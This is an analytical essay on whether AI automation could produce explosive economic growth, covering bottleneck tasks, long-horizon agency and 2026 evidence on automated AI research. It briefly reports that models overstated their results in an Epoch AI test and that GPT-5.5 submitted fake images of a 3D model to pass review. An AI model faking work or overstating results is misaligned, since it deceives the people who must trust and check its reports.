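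To keep it going, AI must continually take over new tasks. Davidson and colleagues therefore conclude that, with complements, a singularity requires automation to become complete eventually and to advance fast enough on the way. The required speed is easy to work out for a single kind of research. As in the earlier sections, concentrating people on a smaller share of tasks, h, multiplies their effective contribution by (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)). Suppose every 1% improvement in technology reduces h by m per cent. Effective research effort then rises by m/(1 − σ) per cent, and that improves technology by r times as much. Progress speeds up if

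$$\frac{r\,m}{1-\sigma} > 1$$

The automated tasks also need enough machines to do them. If better software is the only source of extra AI workers, r itself must be above 1, no matter how quickly automation advances.

Whether r is above 1 for software is uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but two of the three uncertainty ranges include values below 1. The estimates are also based on years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from more chips. And if experiments need ever more computing as AI systems get larger, better software may not be enough to sustain an intelligence explosion.

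The estimates average to an r of about 1.4. At σ = 0.5, m must then be above 0.36, which means people's share of research tasks must shrink by more than 22% every time software doubles in quality. For hardware, with an r of 5, a 7% reduction per doubling is enough.

The next table shows how sharply the outcome depends on this speed. It uses the averages from Chan and colleagues and their estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. The rows with people still involved illustrate the condition and don't come from either paper.

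| People's share of research tasks | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero from the start | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 12 days |
| Falls by 25% with each doubling | 4.5 months | 3 months | 8 weeks |
| Falls by 15% with each doubling | 4.5 months | 12 months | 3.4 years |
| Stays the same | 4.5 months | 6 years | 200 years |

If the share falls by 25% with each doubling, software becomes infinitely good after slightly less than four years, even though people never stop contributing. At 15%, progress slows down, although automation still approaches completion. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly research is automated as well as on whether machines eventually do all of it.

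Software could still improve greatly before a permanent bottleneck slowed it. Suppose people start with half of the research tasks and their share falls by 25% with each twofold improvement in software until it reaches 5%, where it stays. Software would improve 256-fold in just over two years, and after that each twofold improvement would take twice as long as the last.

### Research compared with ordinary work

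Even if software research reached a singularity, weak links in the rest of the economy would limit growth until AI could help with them as well. Aghion and colleagues describe how a superintelligent system might do this by inventing better ways to perform physical tasks. If those inventions came fast enough, output would explode too. But this route fails if some physical process can't be improved beyond a certain point.

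Some economists expect research to matter much less than these models suggest. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% with almost no contribution from automated research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work broadly, and that research contributes less to growth than people in the AI industry assume.

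Davidson and colleagues' numbers partly support Erdil and Barnett. Fully automating the production of goods and services adds 1 to the total in Davidson and colleagues' condition, while fully automating general research adds only 0.53. But hardware research adds 5 and employs very few people compared with the rest of the economy. Erdil and Barnett's case is therefore strongest for general research, such as work on materials or medicines, and weakest for research that makes AI cheaper. Their case is also about where value arises, and a small activity can determine how fast a large one grows. If automated chip research halved the cost of AI workers every year, most of the resulting output would still come from ordinary work.

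### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

AI is taking over research work quickly. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic and OpenAI, report that AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The researchers judge that the gains are still too small for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

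There is less agreement on how much this has sped up progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. It found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

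Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited the unusually strong results of one new model to more computing power and organisational investment. But seven weeks later, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, as saying that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His remark is weaker evidence than the report because it came without figures.

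A twofold acceleration at Anthropic would also be compatible with severe bottlenecks. In Benjamin Jones's formula, with σ at 0.5, progress doubles once AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that account for 29% of the research budget. A fourfold increase requires 50% of the budget, and an eightfold increase requires 65%. So METR's failure to find a bottleneck at this stage is only modest evidence that there won't be one.

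Originality is one possible bottleneck. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the published method, an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on their experiments, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the published method's improvement. They also tended to overstate their results. The test involved a single invention, and a good one, so it can't show how often AI would match an ordinary researcher. But it suggests that people were still needed in 2026 for at least one essential part of AI research.

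Better measurements would help, but they may be hard to get. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another METR publication, reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. An earlier paper, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), notes that most tests cover software engineering and neglect the choice of research ideas. It recommends that companies track the share of their research spending that goes to capital instead of people. That would be especially useful because Benjamin Jones's formula requires spending shares. If AI performed more and more tasks but its share of spending fell, that would suggest a bottleneck.

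### The usual mistake

People can easily quote the 13% threshold without the assumption behind it. Readers who compare it with a report that AI writes 80% of a company's code may conclude that an explosion is already under way.

Code is only one part of software research, and the 13% applies to every sector at once, including factories, hospitals and building sites. If AI performed 26% of software research and nothing elsewhere, the total in the condition would be 0.26, about a quarter of what a singularity requires. This assumes σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, even a total above 1 would soon fall below 1 unless AI kept taking over the tasks people still do.

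## Find which remaining tasks are true bottlenecks

The growth formula used so far unrealistically applies one σ to every task, which implies that any task left to people eventually holds back everything else. If the world never wrote more poetry than it does now, chip factories and power stations could still keep expanding. Growth may therefore depend more on which tasks people keep than on how many.

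### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into bottleneck and supplementary tasks. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. A task is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. His examples of possible bottlenecks are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, logistics, science and national security. His examples of possible supplementary tasks are literature, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and academic economics.

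Suppose craft work earns 20% of income, and its amount stays fixed while everything else grows a hundredfold. If crafts are an essential task and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, output rises 4.8-fold and can never reach more than five times its starting level, however much everything else grows. If crafts instead add a fixed value to the rest of output, total output rises 80-fold and the craft share of income falls to 0.25%.

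Because the definition of a bottleneck includes value, it covers more than weak links. When σ is 2, the drug industry can grow without limit while testing stays fixed, but the value of one more test keeps rising, so testing is still a bottleneck. Every task in a CES formula is a bottleneck in this sense, whatever the value of σ. Jones and Tonetti's model therefore cannot represent supplementary work, and that modeling choice partly explains its pessimistic result about the last 3% of tasks.

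Restrepo assumes that artificial general intelligence exists, by which he means knowing how to do any work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power. He also assumes that computing power grows without limit. The economy then automates every bottleneck, but may leave some supplementary work to people because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. Output eventually grows as fast as computing power.

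If machines also do the research, growth is multiplied by 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' estimate corresponds to a β of about 3, so computing power that grows by 20% a year would give output growth of about 27%. Restrepo's model has no singularity because it takes the growth of computing power as given. Davidson and colleagues assume that a richer economy buys more computing power, so growth in their model can feed on itself and explode.

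Wages fall far behind output. If a machine can do an hour of accounting with $30 of computing power, no firm will pay an accountant more than $30 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero. Restrepo argues that total wages would still be at least as high as before automation, since workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He accepts that this can fail if the zone has to compete for land or energy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, so workers could still be worse off than in today's partly automated economy.

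Thompson and colleagues also relax the condition for growth. AI only needs to perform some set of tasks that is sufficient for output to grow without limit. It doesn't need to replace athletes, because spectators pay to watch humans struggle. "Nearly every task" is then too strong, although AI would still have to do farming, construction, repair and transport even if sport and poetry were left to humans.

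### Physical work that may stay with people

Restrepo assumes that every task can be automated with a finite, though possibly enormous, amount of computing power. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) drops this assumption for some essential physical tasks, so people keep doing them permanently. In an example where cognitive and physical work have equal weight and σ is 1, workers keep half of all income, and output grows at half the rate of computing power if nothing else improves.

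Both results depend on σ being 1. If σ is 0.5, growth stops once output has doubled, and the workers' share of income approaches 100%, as in the drug industry example. If such tasks exist, they could harm growth much more than Bara's example suggests.

But it is hard to see why any physical task should be impossible for a machine, since people do all of them with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. It is more plausible that some tasks need a very large amount of computing power. In Bara's illustration of that case, cognitive work can be automated after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. These dates are unreliable because he appears to treat an estimate of the world's computing capacity per second as capacity per year, and his economy has only about half a million workers. Correcting the first problem cuts the 92 years to about six. Also using a realistic world workforce of 3.5 billion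 raises that to about 50 years, or 14 if computing power doubles every year instead of growing by 22%.

Cost can also delay automation that is already possible. Thompson and colleagues cite a study estimating that, for tasks computer vision could perform, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Five questions about a task

To classify a task, imagine that everything else in the economy grows a hundredfold while the amount of this task stays fixed. Then ask:

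1. Is the task essential? It is if output would stall, or if the price of the task would rise without limit.
2. Can people redesign the work so that they no longer need the task?
3. Will buyers accept a machine?
4. Does the task need a scarce physical input?
5. Does the law reserve it for people?

The last four questions identify what could remove the limit. A legislature can change a licensing rule, but automating a task doesn't create more of a scarce material. Thompson and colleagues say rare earth minerals, for example, could limit growth even if machines did all the work.

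Buyers' preferences are harder to predict. Restrepo asks whether parents would really deny a sick child far better treatment because the machine lacked "the human touch". This argument is persuasive for medicine, where people mostly want the result, but less so for services that people want from a person. *What will be scarce?*, an essay in Imas's newsletter, predicts that a growing share of spending will go to a "relational sector", in which the human provider is part of what the customer buys.

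The following answers are rough judgements about five tasks.

| Task | Essential to growth? | Can redesign remove it? | Will buyers accept a machine? | Scarce physical input? | Does the law reserve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care of a dementia patient | Probably not | Partly, through prevention | Some will | No | Partly |
| Rewiring a building | Yes | Partly, by rebuilding | Yes | Not seriously | Often, through licences |
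| Clinical trial | To medicine, yes | Partly | Uncertain | Patients and time | Parts of it |
| Chip fabrication | Yes | No | Yes | Electricity and special equipment | No |
| Court judgment | Probably not | Often, through arbitration | Uncertain | No | Usually |

If professional carers for dementia patients disappeared today, many relatives would have to leave their jobs, and output would fall. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, the same relatives could stay at home with little effect on output. A task can therefore stop being a bottleneck because other tasks have been automated. However, Thompson and colleagues point out that people spend a larger share of their income on things like health care as they get richer. If families were willing to pay ever more for a human carer, care would become a bottleneck under the second half of Restrepo's definition.

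Rewiring a building is a true bottleneck until robots are good enough to do it and licensing rules allow them to. Factories, data centres and homes all need working electrical systems, and few customers care who installs them. Builders could avoid the most awkward jobs by replacing old buildings with new ones designed for robots, but that would be slow and expensive.

Even when AI designs the drugs, people have to run the clinical trials. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that an ethics board may also have to approve the research. Automation can't shorten a trial that measures survival after five years. Machines could run a hundred such trials at once, but if each generation of drugs builds on the results of the last, there can be only six generations in 30 years. Trials could be shorter if regulators trusted earlier signs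 of success, such as a change in the blood. Slow trials would hold back medicine, but output as a whole could probably grow without new drugs.

**Chip fabrication** is the clearest bottleneck of the five, because in Restrepo's model the growth of computing power determines how fast the whole economy grows. Machines already do much of the work, so the limits are mostly physical. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, reported in 2026 that the construction of AI infrastructure was running into shortages of electricity, advanced semiconductors and grid equipment.

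Restrepo classifies judicial work as supplementary but keeping order as a bottleneck. The two are hard to separate, since contracts are worth little if nobody enforces them. The best argument for his classification is that businesses can avoid the courts by settling or by agreeing in advance to use an arbitrator. If the law required a human judge for every commercial dispute, and disputes grew with the economy, court judgments would become a bottleneck.

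An essential task may also take a long time to stop growth. Suppose the task accounts for 1% of income and the amount of it done never increases. At σ = 0.5, output can still rise a hundredfold, enough for more than 17 years of 30% annual growth. At σ = 0.3, it can rise about sevenfold, enough for seven and a half years. Restrepo's definition concerns growth without limit, so a task can be a bottleneck in his sense without preventing a large burst of growth.

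### Where the extra code went

A bottleneck can be observed directly in software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity, measured by the number of saved changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, MIT Sloan reports.

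Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If the same elasticity holds between coding and the other work behind a release, even unlimited coding would raise releases by only about 33%, and the developers would already have had nearly all of that gain. This inference is fragile, because an elasticity of 1 would also fit the same two percentages, and multiplying coding by 2.8 again would then add another 30% to releases.

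Code review, in which one programmer checks another's changes, is probably one of the human bottlenecks. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms. After AI agents arrived, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so AI had made review harder as well as making code easier to write.

Judged by the five questions, though, code review is unlikely to remain a bottleneck. It needs no scarce material, the law rarely requires a person to do it, and customers seldom know who checked the code. The study is good evidence that weak links slow the gains from a new tool, but weaker evidence that they will limit growth permanently.

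Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps across four large marketplaces, but no increase in total use. The limit there may be how much software people want or have time to use, which better code review wouldn't change.

### Spending and demand

Spending is one of five conditions that Moll and Imas think must all hold for double-digit growth. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on personal services, scarce materials or anything else that isn't fully automated. Somebody has to buy the output, and firms have to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. Automated research has to make technology advance explosively.

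The condition about spending follows from how statisticians measure growth. GDP growth is roughly the average growth of all products, weighted by their shares of spending. If automated products grow by 30% a year and everything else by 2%, GDP grows by 24% while automated products make up 80% of spending, but by less than 8% once their share falls to 20%. The condition about research is too strict, because the burst of growth in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario hardly depends on automated research.

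Spending could shift in this way even if machines did every task. Suppose an automated economy makes only one good, and its productivity rises by 30% a year. Technology then makes a second good possible, with productivity that rises by only 3% a year. Each extra unit of the first good adds less to people's satisfaction than the one before, while each extra unit of the second adds the same amount (their satisfaction is log x₁ + x₂). If the new good takes 90% of spending as soon as it appears, measured growth drops from 30% to about 6%, even though people buy the new good because they prefer it.

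The Baumol effect occurs here even though there is no task that only people can do, so full automation doesn't guarantee explosive GDP growth. But the slowdown may come late. If the second good starts with almost no spending and its share rises gradually, growth in the same model is still 9% after 50 years, and output has risen almost 5,000-fold. New goods could also raise measured growth if their production improved faster than average.

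A shortage of buyers is a different problem. BIS describes a model in which automation moves income from workers, who spend most of it on consumption, into further investment in AI. Firms expect the consumer market to shrink, so they stop paying to automate more tasks. Growth rises, then falls below its old trend of 2% a year, even though the technology could do more. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) likewise warns in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a BIS working paper from October, that a shrinking consumer market could deprive AI innovation of returns.

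*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) starts from the same loss of customers but concludes that firms automate too much, reducing even their own profits. Each firm gets all the savings from replacing its own workers, while the lost spending hurts all firms. Lost demand slows automation if firms respond to the shrinking market, but accompanies too much automation if they ignore their own part in shrinking it.

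Neither result follows from automation alone, because AI owners and firms that build factories also spend money. If owners bought rockets in place of the cars workers would have bought, there would still be plenty to produce. Demand would become a bottleneck only if the rewards for innovation depended heavily on ordinary consumers, and BIS is uncertain whether they do.

Governments could also respond by loosening monetary policy. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) finds that this can turn a slump caused by AI into a boom, although AI makes the choice between inflation and unemployment harder in the short run. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, another essay in Imas's newsletter, concludes that output would shrink only under extreme assumptions, but that weak demand could push growth towards the low end of current forecasts. Weak demand therefore seems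 more likely to slow a burst of growth than to cap it permanently.

### The usual mistake

A remaining task is a bottleneck if output can't keep growing without more of it. This test is more useful than the common approach of counting the tasks AI can't do. In an economy of 1,000 tasks, just ten that AI can't do could hold back growth if they keep the electricity grid running. Growth could continue without limit even if AI can't do 300 of the tasks, as long as output can keep rising without more of them.

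Current spending on the remaining tasks is no better a guide to which are bottlenecks than the number of tasks. Suppose grid repair and restaurant service each earn 1% of income. If restaurants never served more meals than they do today, the rest of the economy could still grow a thousandfold. But if grid repair never increased and σ were 0.5, output could grow at most a hundredfold.

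## Judge whether the bottleneck tasks need long-horizon agency

Keeping a national grid running takes decades of constant work, but a crew can repair a fallen power line in an afternoon. If machines can do bottleneck work like this as a series of short jobs that people assign and check, growth may not require AI with long-horizon agency, the ability to work towards a goal for days or months with little direction. The fourth premise in the chain from growth to danger depends on growth requiring such AI.

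### Four properties that people call agency

Arguments about "agentic" AI often treat four properties as one. A task may take a long time. A system may work without supervision. The work may need strategy, meaning plans that adapt as conditions change or other people react. The goal may be open-ended, such as "make the company more valuable", so the work has no natural end and whoever does it decides what to pursue next.

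Each property can occur without the others. Following trial patients for five years needs almost no strategy. A spam filter works unsupervised, but each decision takes a fraction of a second. A salesperson haggling over a price may need strategy for only half an hour. The table below gives rough judgements about jobs in construction, sales, research and management.

| Job | Takes weeks or more? | Little supervision? | Needs strategy? | Open-ended goal? |
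|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring a room | No | No, inspectors check it | No | No |
| Managing a building site | Yes | Mostly | Yes, when deliveries or weather change | No, the contract sets it |
| Selling to a large company | Yes, through short meetings | Partly | Yes, buyers and rivals react | No |
| Running a planned experiment | Often | Often | Little | No |
| Choosing a research programme | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
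| Running a company | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Largely |

Open-ended goals are the rarest requirement. Even a chief executive answers to a board, though most boards leave a lot for the executive to decide. The definition of long-horizon agency covers only task length and lack of supervision, but fears of losing control of AI are mostly about strategy and open-ended goals.

### Why the remaining work might need agency

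When a project is split into pieces, somebody has to coordinate them. Suppose one AI system schedules deliveries to a building site, another operates the crane and a third tests the wiring. If the steel arrives two weeks late, somebody has to decide which work can go ahead without it, and that decision is an essential task when σ is below 1.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* distinguishes long tasks from large batches of short ones. Solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows which repairs have already failed.

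Errors also compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 dependent steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. These figures assume that a single mistake ruins the project. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, it completes the 100 steps 61% of the time, and if it repairs nine out of ten, 90% of the time. As of February 2026, leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

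People could supply the missing direction, but they might then become the new bottleneck. Chan and colleagues note that automated researchers would produce more code, experiments and decisions to review. Companies might employ fewer researchers, and those who remain could lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors. But automation also frees researchers to do more checking, and AI systems leave detailed logs. Chan and colleagues want companies to measure which effects are stronger.

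### Chains of steps with a check at the end

The bottleneck tasks may not need long-horizon agency, because organisations already divide long projects into short pieces. A hospital takes years to build, but contracts specify what each firm delivers, and inspectors approve each stage before the next begins. Two recent economic models help show how far AI could fit into this arrangement.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a fixed sequence of steps. A firm can give a step to a person, or it can give a run of neighbouring steps to AI and have a person check only the final result. If the result is wrong, the AI repeats the whole run. The expected human time for such a chain is

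$$\frac{t}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n}$$

where *t* is the time one check takes and each *q* is the AI's chance of getting one step right.

In one of the paper's examples, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time, and AI gets them right 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the firm considers each step separately, it uses AI only for the last one, and the work takes 35.4 units in total. If it hands all three to AI, and the check takes 4 units, the total is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The whole run succeeds only about a quarter of the time, mainly because the AI is bad at the middle step, but repeating a short check takes less time than having a person step in.

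The order of the steps also matters. In another example, AI is fairly good at two of four steps. If those two are next to each other, the firm gives both to AI, and human time falls from 28 units to about 24. If other steps separate them, the firm does best using no AI. Demirer, Horton and colleagues find similar patterns in data on AI use, where AI performs neighbouring steps together more often than chance would explain. This supports part of the case for agency, because the savings come from letting AI link steps by itself. But the AI in their model has no strategy or goals of its own.

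The formula also makes the 37% success rate less discouraging. If checking takes the same time regardless of the chain's length, and AI gets each step right 99% of the time, human time per step is lowest when the chain has about 100 steps. A chain that long fails nearly two-thirds of the time, which is acceptable if attempts cost almost nothing and someone catches every failure.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) consider how workers use the time that automation saves them. As in Kremer's theory, the qualities of all the tasks multiply together. When machines take over some tasks, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better. A site manager who divides a 40-hour week equally among ten tasks has four hours for each. If AI takes over six, she has ten hours for each of the other four, including the decision about the late steel. Partial automation can therefore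 raise such workers' income.

That is a reason for people to keep directing the work while they are better at it. But Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may need to automate several tasks together, even when machine quality improves smoothly. A manager's tasks could therefore pass to AI in large groups.

### A month-long project

Suppose a project would take one person 160 hours, or 20 eight-hour days, and AI gets each hour's worth of work right 99% of the time. A person needs ten minutes to check an hour's work, half an hour to check a day's work and eight hours to check the whole project. These times are invented, and we assume at first that the person catches every mistake.

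| When a person checks | Chance that the AI's work passes | Human time if AI retries failed work | Human time if a person redoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 99% | 27 hours | 28 hours |
| Every day | 92% | 11 hours | 22 hours |
| Only at the end | 20% | 40 hours | 136 hours |
| Never | No check | None, but the project fails four times in five | None, for the same reason |

Daily checks are the most efficient of the three schedules that catch mistakes. If AI can fix its failures by trying again, one person can supervise almost 15 such projects a month instead of carrying out one. Human direction then becomes a weak link in the sense used earlier, because output per worker can rise no more than about 15-fold unless people check less often or more quickly. That rise is still enough for ten years of 30% annual growth if people can supervise all work this way and there are enough machines.

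Whether retrying works depends on why the AI failed. METR reports that an agent built on GPT-5, an older model, always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A person has to do the tasks that the AI always fails. This raises the human time for a project with a single check at the end from 40 hours to 136, which removes most of the benefit of automating it. The 100-step chain is the best length only if failures are random.

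Frequent checks can also delay the project. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If the AI were ten times faster, it would finish the project in about 16 hours, but the hourly checks would take 27 hours. Even with checks, if the person misses one faulty piece in ten, the finished project is free of mistakes only about 85% of the time, whether the checks are hourly or daily.

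Higher reliability makes it more attractive to let AI work without interim checks. If AI is 99.9% reliable per hour, a single check at the end takes about nine hours of human time, including retries, which is slightly less than daily checks take. Better models can also reduce the human time needed by speeding up the work people still do. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with one of two models on making a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, but it suggests that people's share of a project can shrink quickly without disappearing.

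### What the benchmarks of long tasks measure

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well AI handles long tasks. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert would take. It therefore measures task difficulty, and METR warns that it doesn't show how long a system can work alone.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra expected the longest AI time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working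 week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a month of work in about seven months.

If mistakes are equally likely in every hour, an AI with a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task is about 98.3% reliable per hour. It would complete a day's work 87% of the time and a 160-hour project 6% of the time. These rates are somewhat worse than in the example, and METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work.

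The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyses the data and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under different methods. But if the figures for how long tasks take humans were all wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

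Equal proportional increases in task length don't always mean equal increases in difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

The November update also tested judgement, where models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

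There is a similar gap on real projects. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects from freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% of projects in July 2026, compared with 8.3% for the next-best model and 2.5% for the best system eight months earlier. Fable 5 had three times the budget per project of the other new models, which may explain some of its lead.

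Longer projects in this index were not reliably harder for AI. Many of the projects need specialised software and visual judgment, so AI's failures may have little to do with agency. The index also tests whether AI can replace human reviewers. Automated reviewers overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model itself.

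OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (2025) covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in 71% of comparisons. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average, while the freelance projects average about 29 hours, so length may explain part of the gap between 71% and 16.1%. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions and require a single finished product, so even a perfect score would not show that AI can manage a project as conditions change.

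Shorter jobs can also be hard for AI. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even the newest models fell short of the standard for employees.

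In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR-style estimates of AI's task horizon with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-style estimates are extrapolated from another index, but a gap that large is a good reason not to treat a week-long horizon as a week of ordinary work.

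### From software projects to bottleneck work

Two large software projects in 2026 show how much AI can do when the goal is clear. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

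Both projects were long, but a rewrite has an unusually clear goal, because the new program should do what the old one did. Programmers can compare the two automatically, so checking takes little effort. Both projects show that one person can direct an enormous amount of work, but people chose and supervised them, so neither shows that AI can set goals or work for months without direction.

Research is a harder test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to give a useful failure rate, but the result fits METR's finding that AI is weaker at judgement than at work with a checkable answer.

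Most of the likely bottlenecks outside research have fairly clear goals. An electrician's customer says what the building needs, and an inspector can test the wiring. Engineers at a chip factory can measure how many of the chips work. People or fixed procedures could therefore set the goals and approve each stage, while AI does the work in between. The AI would need to recover from mistakes and adapt to surprises, so some long-horizon agency would be useful, but it wouldn't need to choose its own goals.

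Physical work weakens one part of the case for splitting projects up. The chain model treats failed attempts as free, which is almost true of software, but a builder who pours a foundation badly can't delete it and try again. Frequent checks are worth more on a building site than in a software company, so the human time per project would fall more slowly.

### Inferring strategy from length

A task can be long without requiring whoever does it to plan strategically or pursue goals of their own. An AI that completes a week-long programming task has shown that it can keep track of many steps that depend on one another. But it may have done so by following a detailed specification and running tests after every change, without having to outwit a rival or decide what the program was for.

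Even a short task can require strategy. A half-hour negotiation over the price of electricity may require more strategy than spending 11 days converting Bun from one programming language to another.

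## Judge whether many specialised systems could cover the tasks

If people can divide bottleneck work into short jobs and check the results, a different AI system could do each kind of job. Covering nearly every task would then not require any one system to have abilities as broad as a human's, and the fourth premise would be wrong about generality as well as agency. This depends on whether specialised systems can together do all the tasks, and whether the rarer tasks earn enough to pay for a specialised system.

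### What AlphaFold did for drug discovery

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is a clear case of a successful specialised system. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, has no long-term goals, and can do nothing outside its area of biology. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2022, the company had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's developers later shared in a Nobel Prize.

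Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists look for molecules that will attach to it. But researchers still have to choose the protein, make the molecule, check whether it is poisonous and test it on patients, and AlphaFold left those steps largely unchanged. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can check a proposed solution at almost no cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

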